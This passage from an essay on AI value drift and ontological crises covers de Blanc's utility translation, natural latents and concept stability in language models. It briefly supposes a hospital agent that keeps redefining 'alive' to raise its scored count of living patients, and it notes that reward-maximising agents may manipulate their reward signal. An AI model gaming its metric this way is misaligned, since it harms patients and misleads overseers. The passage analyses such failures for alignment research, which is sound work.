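| 12 | 60° | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| 18 | 90° | 0.996 | 0 |
| 36 | 180° | 0.996 | −1 |

After 18 revisions the arrow is at a right angle to the original, and after 36 the agent wants the opposite of what it first wanted. Anyone who compares the arrow only with its predecessor will miss this change, because the cosine similarity is 0.996 every time.

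The direction of the turns matters a great deal. If each 5-degree turn went in a random direction, the expected cosine with the original after n turns would be (cos 5°)^n, or about 0.996^n. It would still be 0.93 after 18 turns and would take about 180 turns to fall to 0.5, compared with 12 when every turn goes the same way.

So the agents to worry about are those with a reason to keep revising in one direction. Suppose the hospital scores its agent by the number of patients it reports as alive. Any revision that makes "alive" a little easier to apply will raise the score. The agent might start by counting patients who can breathe unaided, then add those on ventilators, then bodies with an occasional heartbeat, and eventually organs in storage. It could defend each step as a small clarification.

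Comparing the agent's values with the original ones as well as the latest ones would limit drift, but the distance from the original doesn't distinguish an agent that has learned a lot from one that has lost its goal. A rule that the cosine with the original must stay above 0.9 would allow five turns in the same direction and forbid the sixth, even if every turn was a real improvement. For example, the medical understanding of death has changed a lot since 1800, and few doctors would want to go back.

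### Does "ought" have a role of its own?

Discoveries in biology can change what "alive" applies to, but an agent's most basic values may use words such as "ought" and "better", whose meaning doesn't depend on any particular fact. Ralph Wedgwood's *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) argues that moral terms get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning, which is reasoning that ends in an intention or an action.

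Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, explains Wedgwood's rule for "better". Accepting that x is, all things considered, a better thing for you to do now than y commits you to intending to do x rather than y if you do either. This means that if it is rational for you to accept the judgement, it is rational for you to have the intention. The hospital agent can follow this rule while it thinks A is better and keep following it after it decides that B is better. A new theory of the body can't alter the rule, because the rule doesn't mention hearts or brains.

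The proposal also explains why moral words seem to guide action in a way that other words don't. You can reasonably answer "So what?" when someone tells you that an action is unpleasant, but that is a much stranger answer when they tell you it is wrong. On Wedgwood's view, someone who saw no connection between "better" and what to do wouldn't have the concept of "better".

If this is right, "better" keeps its meaning however much the agent learns, but we still need to know what the word refers to. Wedgwood thinks that the rule settles this too. "Better" refers to whatever relation makes it correct to prefer doing x to doing y, much as the rules for "and" settle when "P and Q" is true. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that the rule isn't enough to determine what the word refers to. Someone could follow it perfectly without being sensitive to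 any property, and then there seems to be no reason to think that their word refers to one.

Wedgwood can answer that there are independent reasons to think that moral words refer to real properties, and that the rule only identifies which ones. Sinclair objects that two concepts could then have the same rule even though only one of them refers to anything. Sinclair thinks that moral concepts have practical roles, but concludes that their ties to motivation distinguish them and that moral concepts don't describe any real property.

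### Moral Twin Earth

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons give a thought experiment that supports the idea that moral words keep their meaning through large differences in what people apply them to. They argue against the view that "good" and "right" work like "water", and so refer to whatever property regulates people's use of them. They suppose that humans, after ideal reflection, would all accept a theory on which the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, while Martians would all accept one based on duties. Different properties would then regulate the two groups' uses of "right". If the word worked like "water", a human who said that lying to save a life was right and a Martian who denied it could both be speaking truly, about different things.

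That seems wrong. If humans and Martians met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. In the original version, the other planet is Moral Twin Earth, where people use the same words as we do. Horgan and Timmons add the case of Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who disagreed about whether it is wrong for governments to spend money on welfare. Further reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree, but it would be strange to conclude that they meant different things by "wrong". Defenders of the "water" view usually either try to explain away these intuitions or, as *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes, develop an account of moral language that avoids the problem.

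The same reasoning applies to one agent at two times. Suppose the warden judges actions by their consequences this year and by duties next year. If "right" keeps its practical role, the later warden disagrees with the earlier one about what is right, and has changed their mind. Being able to say this is an advantage over radical holism. But the warden's values have changed a great deal even though the word "right" has kept its meaning.

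### The same role, a different application

Matti Eklund doubts that a practical role can determine what "ought" refers to. Lau describes that role as a pattern of behaviour and feeling. When we judge that we ought to do something, we are usually motivated to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame those who fail to. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) imagines a community whose word "ought*" has exactly this role but refers to a different property. Each community knows which actions its own word applies to. If we say that people ought to be guided by "ought", they can reply, just as truly, that people ought* to be guided by "ought*".

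Eklund's case is possible only if a word's role doesn't fix its reference. He gives two reasons to think it doesn't. Prominent theories of how moral words refer appeal to other things, such as causal connections with the world, and it is mysterious how a role in motivating people could single out a property. Even if role does fix reference, he thinks a similar problem arises for communities whose moral words have somewhat different roles from ours.

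In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even knowing what "ought" refers to wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but a similar term with a different reference, "ought*", applies to letting the five die. We could know both facts and still have to decide which to act on, and Clarke-Doane holds that no further fact could replace that decision.

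This limits how much a stable "ought" helps an agent whose world model changes. The hospital agent can follow Wedgwood's rule perfectly before and after it revises its concept of life, and each time it will sincerely say that it is doing what it ought to do. A warden who went from protecting foxes to exterminating them would say so just as sincerely. The role of "ought" survives these changes because it is compatible with almost any goal, so its survival doesn't show that an agent has kept its original goals. To know whether the five patients matter, the agent still needs a concept such as "alive" or "person", and a new model of the body can disrupt those concepts.

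### Ontological crises in humans

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) examines what happens when the agent's model no longer contains such concepts at all. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains ordinary objects, people and pets, and its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of affairs, takes those objects as input. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives any coins or sofas, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

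Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". We treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, and we can be selfish by treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. Physics contains no such labels, so an artificial agent whose model consisted only of particles would need to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

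Yet most people learn some physics without any crisis. One reader commented that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat. According to Dai, we keep our everyday ontology and values, and consult physics only in the limited circumstances where it improves our predictions, so we never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain.

If Dai is right, people's beliefs don't form the single web that premise 3 requires. A physicist can replace one theory of matter with another while their everyday concepts keep the same role in their decisions. But this stability depends on people rarely needing both models to answer the same question. Doctors faced such a question when ventilators came into use. Dai expects that minds with many copies, or minds merged without clear boundaries, would raise similar questions about our concepts of "self" and "other people".

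Dai also disagrees with the LessWrong entry that gives loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis. An ontology of gods, oneself, other people and matter barely changes when the number of gods is set to zero, and the ontology of physics is much further from both. That seems right about the ontology, but the change in a believer's values may still be large. Another reader pointed out that someone might put pleasing God, even slightly, before everything else. They would never have needed to settle their other priorities, except by working out which ones God preferred. If they removed only God from their ontology, they would have to settle all of those priorities for the first time.

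Dai hopes that a single general algorithm could take an agent from any ontology to any other, and that finding it might solve many ethical problems at once. But many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation of their values. Dai suspects there may not be one, because evolution put our present world models together piecemeal. In that case, Dai says, nihilism might be a reasonable response, and we may do no better than the robot.

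## Can a goal be carried into a new ontology by matching roles?

Dai's robot wouldn't have crashed if something had translated states of its new model back into states of the old one. A year earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) had described a way to build such a translation for simple models. The method compares only the roles that states play in the two models, so a computer can calculate sameness of role.

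De Blanc first considered an easier solution, stating the agent's goal in terms of its own sensor readings. The possible readings stay the same however much the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, avoids the problem in this way because it maximises a reward signal. But people build agents to change the world. A signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

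### Roles as matrices

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Chance can affect both the move and the reading. Two kinds of matrix describe the whole model:

- There is a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x. Each column stands for a current state and lists the probability of every possible next state.
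- There is one sensor matrix A. Each column stands for a state and lists the probability of every reading in that state.

These matrices contain a state's entire role, which is what the agent perceives there and where each action leads, but not the state's name.

The old model's matrices are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁. The translation is a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. It runs from new to old because the utility function U is defined only on old states. The translated utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

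De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. φ should match every state with its counterpart if the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same. De Blanc expected the second case to matter most, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

To find φ, we also need a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. The maps are good if each model can stand in for the other:

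1. Start in a state of the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the result back.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The same test runs in the opposite direction, and a similar one checks that translated states produce the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and large when q gives a low probability to things that p treats as likely. For two matrices, D is the sum over their columns. A computer then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

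Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in both sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. De Blanc's text describes the version above.)

De Blanc's method avoids Fodor and Lepore's circularity charge the way ABSURDIST does, by working out all the matches together. It can also divide a state between two counterparts, which ABSURDIST cannot do.

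### Four squares become five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor distinguishes only the left end, the right end and anywhere else. It then discovers that there are five squares. This is the best φ that the program found in ten runs:

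| New square | Old counterpart |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

De Blanc's agent wanted to stand at the right end. We can use the same φ to translate a different goal, standing on the second square.

| Goal | Utilities of the old squares | Utilities of the new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
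| Second square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |

The first goal comes through unchanged. The second survives only by degree, because the middle square now counts as about half a success.

That half affects what the agent does. The agent can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so if it wants to be on the second square, it has to keep stepping off and back on. In the old corridor it could step off in either direction, since either way it spent half its time on the second square. In the new corridor, stepping left still earns an average of 0.5 per step, but stepping right earns (1 + 0.503)/2, or about 0.75. The agent will now always step right, although its original goal didn't favour that direction.

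The middle square is also where the two models fit worst. If the agent is there and moves right, the new model predicts square 4 with certainty. Translating into the old model puts the agent on old square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so moving right takes it to old square 3 or the right end. Translating back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true for the old model, whose two inner squares return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85. (The printed 0.137 chance that the third square returns as the first should be about 0.001, because the chances must add up to 1.) But the new model's middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. Some loss of this kind is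 unavoidable, because no map can send five states through four and recover them all.

### What structure leaves undecided

Besides structure, De Blanc's method relies on the assumption that the agent has the same sensors and actions under both models, and it holds these fixed when matching the two. If the program could also relabel "left" and "right", a map that reversed the corridor would score just as well, and the agent might end up at the wrong end.

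De Blanc leaves open what happens when an agent's sensors or motors change. For a real agent, it may not even be clear what counts as a sensor or a motor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its environment has no well-defined input and output channels. A robot that builds itself a new camera has changed its sensors by acting on the world, and may need a translation for the readings too. *Embedded Agency* lists ontological crises among the open problems for such agents.

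Even fixed anchors don't always settle the translation. Suppose a sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one. The agent wants the ball to be red. It can swap the ball for one of the other colour or leave it alone, but none of its sensors detects the colour. Now it adopts a new model of the box with the same structure. A map that matches red with red and a map that matches red with blue both get a perfect score of zero. On Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms, a term with two equally good candidates names nothing. De Blanc's program would return whichever map it happened to reach, so the agent might end up trying to make the ball blue.

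The search causes a similar problem even when there is only one best map. De Blanc's program starts from random values and makes small improvements until no small change helps. In the corridor example, different runs ended at several different maps, some better than others. So two copies of an agent could start with the same goal, make the same discovery and end up with different goals. De Blanc also says the method is too slow for large models, although later work has translated between the far larger embedding spaces of language models.

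Using more anchors can give a firmer translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a way of describing each possible course of events by a list of numerical features. A "linear ontology translation" is a linear function that turns one ontology's list into the other's for every course of events. Suppose an old goal is a weighted sum of old features, and such a function turns the new features into the old ones. Then the goal is also a weighted sum of new features, and every course of events keeps exactly its old value. This works only if the new features preserve all the information in the old ones and somebody knows how both ontologies describe the same events.

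A perfect structural match could still fail to serve the goal's purpose. Suppose the designers told the agent to stand at the right end because there was a charging socket there. The agent should go to the fifth square if the socket is on the end wall, but to the fourth if it is three steps from the left wall. De Blanc mentions the fourth square as a possible answer, but thinks it stretches plausibility. He is right if all we know is the goal, since the utility function records which square the designers chose but not why.

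### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes starting from what the old concept was tracking. In his example, a species values warmth for its own sake, and not just the feeling of warmth. Its scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair because heat is not a basic part of physics, or it could conclude that heat has been the motion of particles all along and go on valuing it.

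Yudkowsky recommends the second response. If X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. This is a recommendation about values, and no experiment could establish it. But Yudkowsky argues that the despairing response also contains a recommendation, to value only what is basic to physics. A good rescue should give roughly the values we would have had if we had grown up knowing the truth without anyone suggesting it was upsetting.

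A creature that has stopped caring about warmth and one that cares about the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so consistency can't be used to choose between the two responses. The hospital agent was in the same position, since by either standard of life it should not switch to the other. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still confused and hasn't chosen. That is a reasonable way to persuade a person, but an artificial agent may have only its utility function, with no such intuitions to appeal to.

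The rule also requires a single Y. If the species had always put the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire in one category, and then learned that they have little in common physically, it might decide to value both, or the discovery might change how it felt about one of them. Yudkowsky says only that this calls for a more complicated rescue, which the warden with two species of fox also needs.

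The proposal does improve on structural matching when a goal rests on a mistake. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had come to value the fluid. The nearest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be silly to start valuing electricity. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attaching those to the motion of particles. Someone who believed that right actions were whatever God commanded, and then lost their faith, could do the same with the feelings behind that belief.

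To go back like this, an agent needs to know how it got its goal. De Blanc's corridor agent knows only four numbers. Designers could give an agent a record of their reasons, but it would still have to decide how far back to go. For example, the belief that everyone has equal rights developed partly from the belief that God created everyone equal. Few people who stop believing that God did so would want to discard equal rights as a mistake. Yudkowsky gives arguments both for keeping such beliefs and for starting again without them, and doesn't choose between the two.

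### Concepts that are sure to have a counterpart

Both proposals deal with a crisis after it has happened. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked whether an agent could choose concepts in advance that any later model would have to include. They study latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. Most goals concern such variables. Doctors, for example, want their patients to be alive and use a monitor's readings only as evidence. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to teaching human values to AI systems, which need something in their own models that corresponds to what people care about.

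Take two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the two portions, and let Λ be the temperature. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, neither portion gives you any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

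Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Either portion contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature precisely, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by observing those in the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

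Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, or they would still be correlated once he knew it. Alice can work out her latent from either one, so it is part of that shared information and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use a complete description of X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁ there is nothing more to learn about it from X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's, then X₁ must determine it. The same goes for X₂, so Alice's latent must satisfy redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

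The result still holds approximately if the two conditions hold approximately. Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the majority side (whichever of heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The majority side is almost always the same in both batches, so someone who sees only the second has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.) By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has an average uncertainty of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

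Often no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are certain to share some feature and are independent once you know that feature.

In an example from a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, so temperature fails the redundancy condition. But it meets a weaker one, because once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin. If both signs appear at about the same temperature, then whether the temperature is above or below that point is a coarser variable that does satisfy the redundancy condition.

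In August 2025, the post gave a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, one that satisfies redundancy also exists, to a comparable degree of approximation. One step was invalid, but a computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. The new proof makes natural latents easier to find, although the concept guaranteed a counterpart may be coarser than the one in the goal. An agent that wanted the room at exactly 20 degrees would be sure of a counterpart only for "above the fogging point" and "below it". If the room had two good thermometers, the agent could be sure of a counterpart for the exact temperature.

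Sam Eisenstat's related theory, which Abram Demski introduces in *Condensation*, covers models with many latents, each of which helps explain a different group of observations. Such models are closer to a real ontology, where we have to match "fox", "den" and "valley" to counterparts all at once.

### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over into future theories. Newton's "mass" is a good test. Two careful measurements of a slow body's mass give nearly the same result, and their errors are independent, so mass is approximately a natural latent over the two results. If Einstein's theory predicts the same results, it must contain something that determines what Newtonians called "mass". Field's two candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass, both qualify, because at low speeds each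 practically determines the other. So we can be sure that "mass" has a translation without knowing which of the two Newton was talking about.

A concept can even have a counterpart when it refers to nothing. Suppose a phlogiston chemist burns two samples of the same fuel and explains their similar burning times by the amount of phlogiston in the fuel. A modern chemist predicts the same times but explains them by the fuel's composition, so the composition determines what the first chemist called the "amount of phlogiston". Someone who wanted to keep phlogiston out of a warehouse can still keep out things that burn easily. That may be all they wanted, even though the phlogiston they believed they were keeping out never existed.

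The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but an agent that has just made a discovery predicts some things differently from its earlier self. The theorem may still apply, because Alice and Bob only have to agree about two sets of observations, and a new theory usually gives the same predictions as the old one in most familiar cases. But approximate agreement about those observations isn't always enough.

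*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two agents model a communication channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the whole million-bit message. The other is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to the input, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, even though their latents differ by a million bits.

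The post also offers a partial repair, using other natural latents for the same two agents, built by redrawing each observation at random given the rest. With these, the agents still disagree about which values of the latent to expect, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would tell them about the channel. The post later proved a similar bound for any pair of models, but it weakens as the number of variables grows.

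One reader wondered whether there was anything to repair. A new paper might describe an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, and researchers would reorganise their concepts after reading very little text. That seems right, so an agent with little left to learn can't conclude that its concepts are safe.

Even when two agents expect exactly the same observations, the translation shows only that their concepts match in the cases they expect. Suppose that, before ventilators became common, one patient in 10,000 with a heartbeat had no brain function, and every patient without a heartbeat had none either. Knowing whether a patient's heart was beating would then have left an average uncertainty of at most 0.0015 bits about whether the brain was working, far less than the 0.12 bits in the coin example. By this measure, "alive" meaning "has a heartbeat" and "alive" meaning "has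 a working brain" were almost the same concept. But the hospital agent has five patients on ventilators who are all alive in the first sense and not in the second. The error is averaged over the patients people expected under the old model, so patients like these hardly affected it.

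## What do language models show about meaning by role?

Researchers can measure how the roles of concepts change in a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. A model trained only on text learns how words go together without any contact with foxes or patients. It stores what it learns as numbers, which researchers can compare before and after training the model on something new.

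### Roles without reference

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people until it can use their words correctly. If it had to find a coconut, it wouldn't know which object to look for.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, microscopic, or larger than a house, so the term's meaning can't depend on what stamps look like. People pay for stamps and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered, so the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes when their meanings do. Once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Fodor and Lepore object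 to changes in meaning spreading this way, but here the spread seems harmless and even useful.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these roles because people's concepts produced the text. In the same way, astronomers can learn about gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but think the parts it does have are enough to give the word some meaning.

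Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if someone intends something by them. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think a language model has no such intentions, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same numbers in both cases. But the numbers are the same only at the input. As Grindrod, Porter and Hansen explain, current models then adjust each word's numbers to fit the surrounding text, so the two uses can end up with different representations. This removes one reason for denying that models have intentions, though it doesn't prove that they have them.

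A model might instead borrow reference from the people who wrote its training text, as Putnam relied on people who could recognise elms when he used the word "elm". Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Kripke, reply that borrowing also requires an intention to use the word for the same thing as the people it came from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

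Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to conceptual role semantics that a model's outputs could follow the introduction and elimination rules for "and" perfectly without meaning "and". An electrical AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, but it doesn't mean "and". The rules give "and" its meaning only if they connect propositions, and in their view a model's outputs don't express any. This seems right about "and" taken alone, but a role theorist explains the other words by their roles too, and nothing in an AND-gate has a role like that of "fox". The claim that the outputs express no propositions comes from the argument about intentions, so the AND-gate adds little support for it.

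They have a better argument against relying on internal structure alone. If a community's sentences followed exactly the same patterns as English but meant very different things, a model trained on its text would end up with the same numbers as one trained on English. So, as in Putnam's Twin Earth case, those numbers can't determine what the words refer to, though they might still give the words narrow content.

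Language-processing researchers are also divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. But we can study how roles change in these models without deciding whether the roles amount to meanings.

### Concepts learned from text

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested language models on a reverse dictionary task. Each prompt gave example descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. LLaMA3-70B, the main model, produced the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.4% with 24.

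They also tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asking about the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. So its answer depended on how the other concepts related to their words as well as on the description itself.

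Next, they compared the relations among the model's internal states, using a method like Laakso and Cottrell's. The pattern of similarities among concepts after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The other models that did well on the task also had patterns similar to one another's.

The study compared the model with two sets of human judgements. For one set, people rated how similar two words were. For the other, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out.

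| | LLaMA3-70B | Sense vectors | FastText word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Agreement on the odd one out | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |

The last two columns are for older methods, which give each sense or each word a fixed list of numbers. The first result is impressive. The second is less impressive because guessing would be right a third of the time and the sense vectors did nearly as well, although people sometimes disagree on this task too. The experiment shows that text alone can produce much of the structure of human concepts, and that this structure stays stable when the examples change, though changing the examples is a much smaller change than adopting a new theory.

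### Meaning as a pattern of neighbours

Similarity also gives holists a new reply to the instability objection. A language model represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, and words used in similar ways have vectors close together. Any further training changes the numbers. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen call this absolute instability and argue that it doesn't matter, because rotating the whole space would change every coordinate without changing the distances between words. They argue that differential instability, a change in how words are placed relative to one another, does matter. In their view, a word means the same in two spaces to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

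They first tested this with a simple model of Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words. Each word's coordinates were counts of how often every other word occurred within ten words of it. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words, set in a café. In a larger test, they trained one small neural network on 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same text plus 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

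| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | very common | very common | 10 of 10, with two changing places |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

The similarity scores for "know" all changed slightly, which a radical holist would count as a change in meaning, but its neighbours stayed the same. "Glass" moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter". That seems right, because the word had begun to refer mostly to things people drink from. "Atomism" kept most of its neighbours even though nearly all its uses were new. Words like these are harder to move in a larger body of text, because their neighbours' positions are already settled.

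How many neighbours must two people share to understand each other? Grindrod, Porter and Hansen suggest that communication succeeds by degrees, and that people notice a failure only when it has consequences. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't like. We had meant slightly different things by "peas" all along. The hospital agent's patients may also discover a difference in meaning only through its consequences, which for them could be fatal.

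A list of neighbours isn't enough to identify a goal, for two reasons. First, words with similar uses can support very different inferences. "Must" is the second-nearest neighbour of "can" in the larger test, but "You can leave" gives no reason to infer "You must leave". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires more than similarity. Second, neighbours can change together. If the hospital agent adopts the brain standard, "alive", "living" and "dead" all apply to different patients, but the words may stay as close to one another as before.

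In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that separately trained models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but items still had similar close neighbours across networks.

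*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge, because a measure of which items are connected across the whole space also shows convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to the measures. For example, neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets, where a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance. The first two groups agree that exact distances converge less than relations do. This supports defining sameness of meaning by neighbours rather than by coordinates or distances, but it doesn't show what the shared structure is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that settling this question requires a separate criterion for what fixes content.

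### Are words built from features?

Another line of research suggests that a word's meaning in these models might not depend on other words. A model represents far more features of text than it has units, so a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reproduces the first one's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. Many of those units respond to something recognisable, such as references to salt, and correspond to states that affect what the model does. When researchers strengthened the state for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge and even claimed to be it.

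Perhaps "king" gets its meaning from features such as masculine, royal and leader, rather than from being close to "queen" and "prince". If so, a change elsewhere in the web needn't affect "king" as long as it keeps those features. A concept could then have a fixed core, which could help values stay stable.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that the features found so far aren't basic parts of meaning. They combine to reproduce the model's activations, but that doesn't make them basic parts of meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, you could rebuild many words from the same strips, but you would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

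Grindrod then looks at the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator describes growing grim about the mouth. Only four features were noticeably active, which makes it an unusually clean case:

| Feature | Activation, as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and "grown" | 45.44 |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
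| Verbs to do with the body | 8.29 |

These features describe the role of "growing" in the sentence quite well. But the feature for "grow" contributes the most, so the analysis explains "growing" mainly by the meaning of "grow" and doesn't break growth down into anything simpler.

Larger autoencoders don't seem to get closer to basic meanings. A small one might have five features, for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one can instead have six, one for each combination of shape and color, such as "blue square", so that it uses fewer features at a time. Some autoencoders have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words. Others learn odd categories, such as women's names except "Lily".

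Grindrod therefore treats features as extra points in the same network of similarities as words. This saves holism if the features are countable. But a continuous space has a third direction between any two, and a network can't easily represent infinitely many points. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible, but it rests on intuition rather than measurement. Better methods might also still find a real core of basic meanings. Newer autoencoders that favour general features produce somewhat more general ones, though still nothing like a list of basic meanings.

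### Translating without a dictionary

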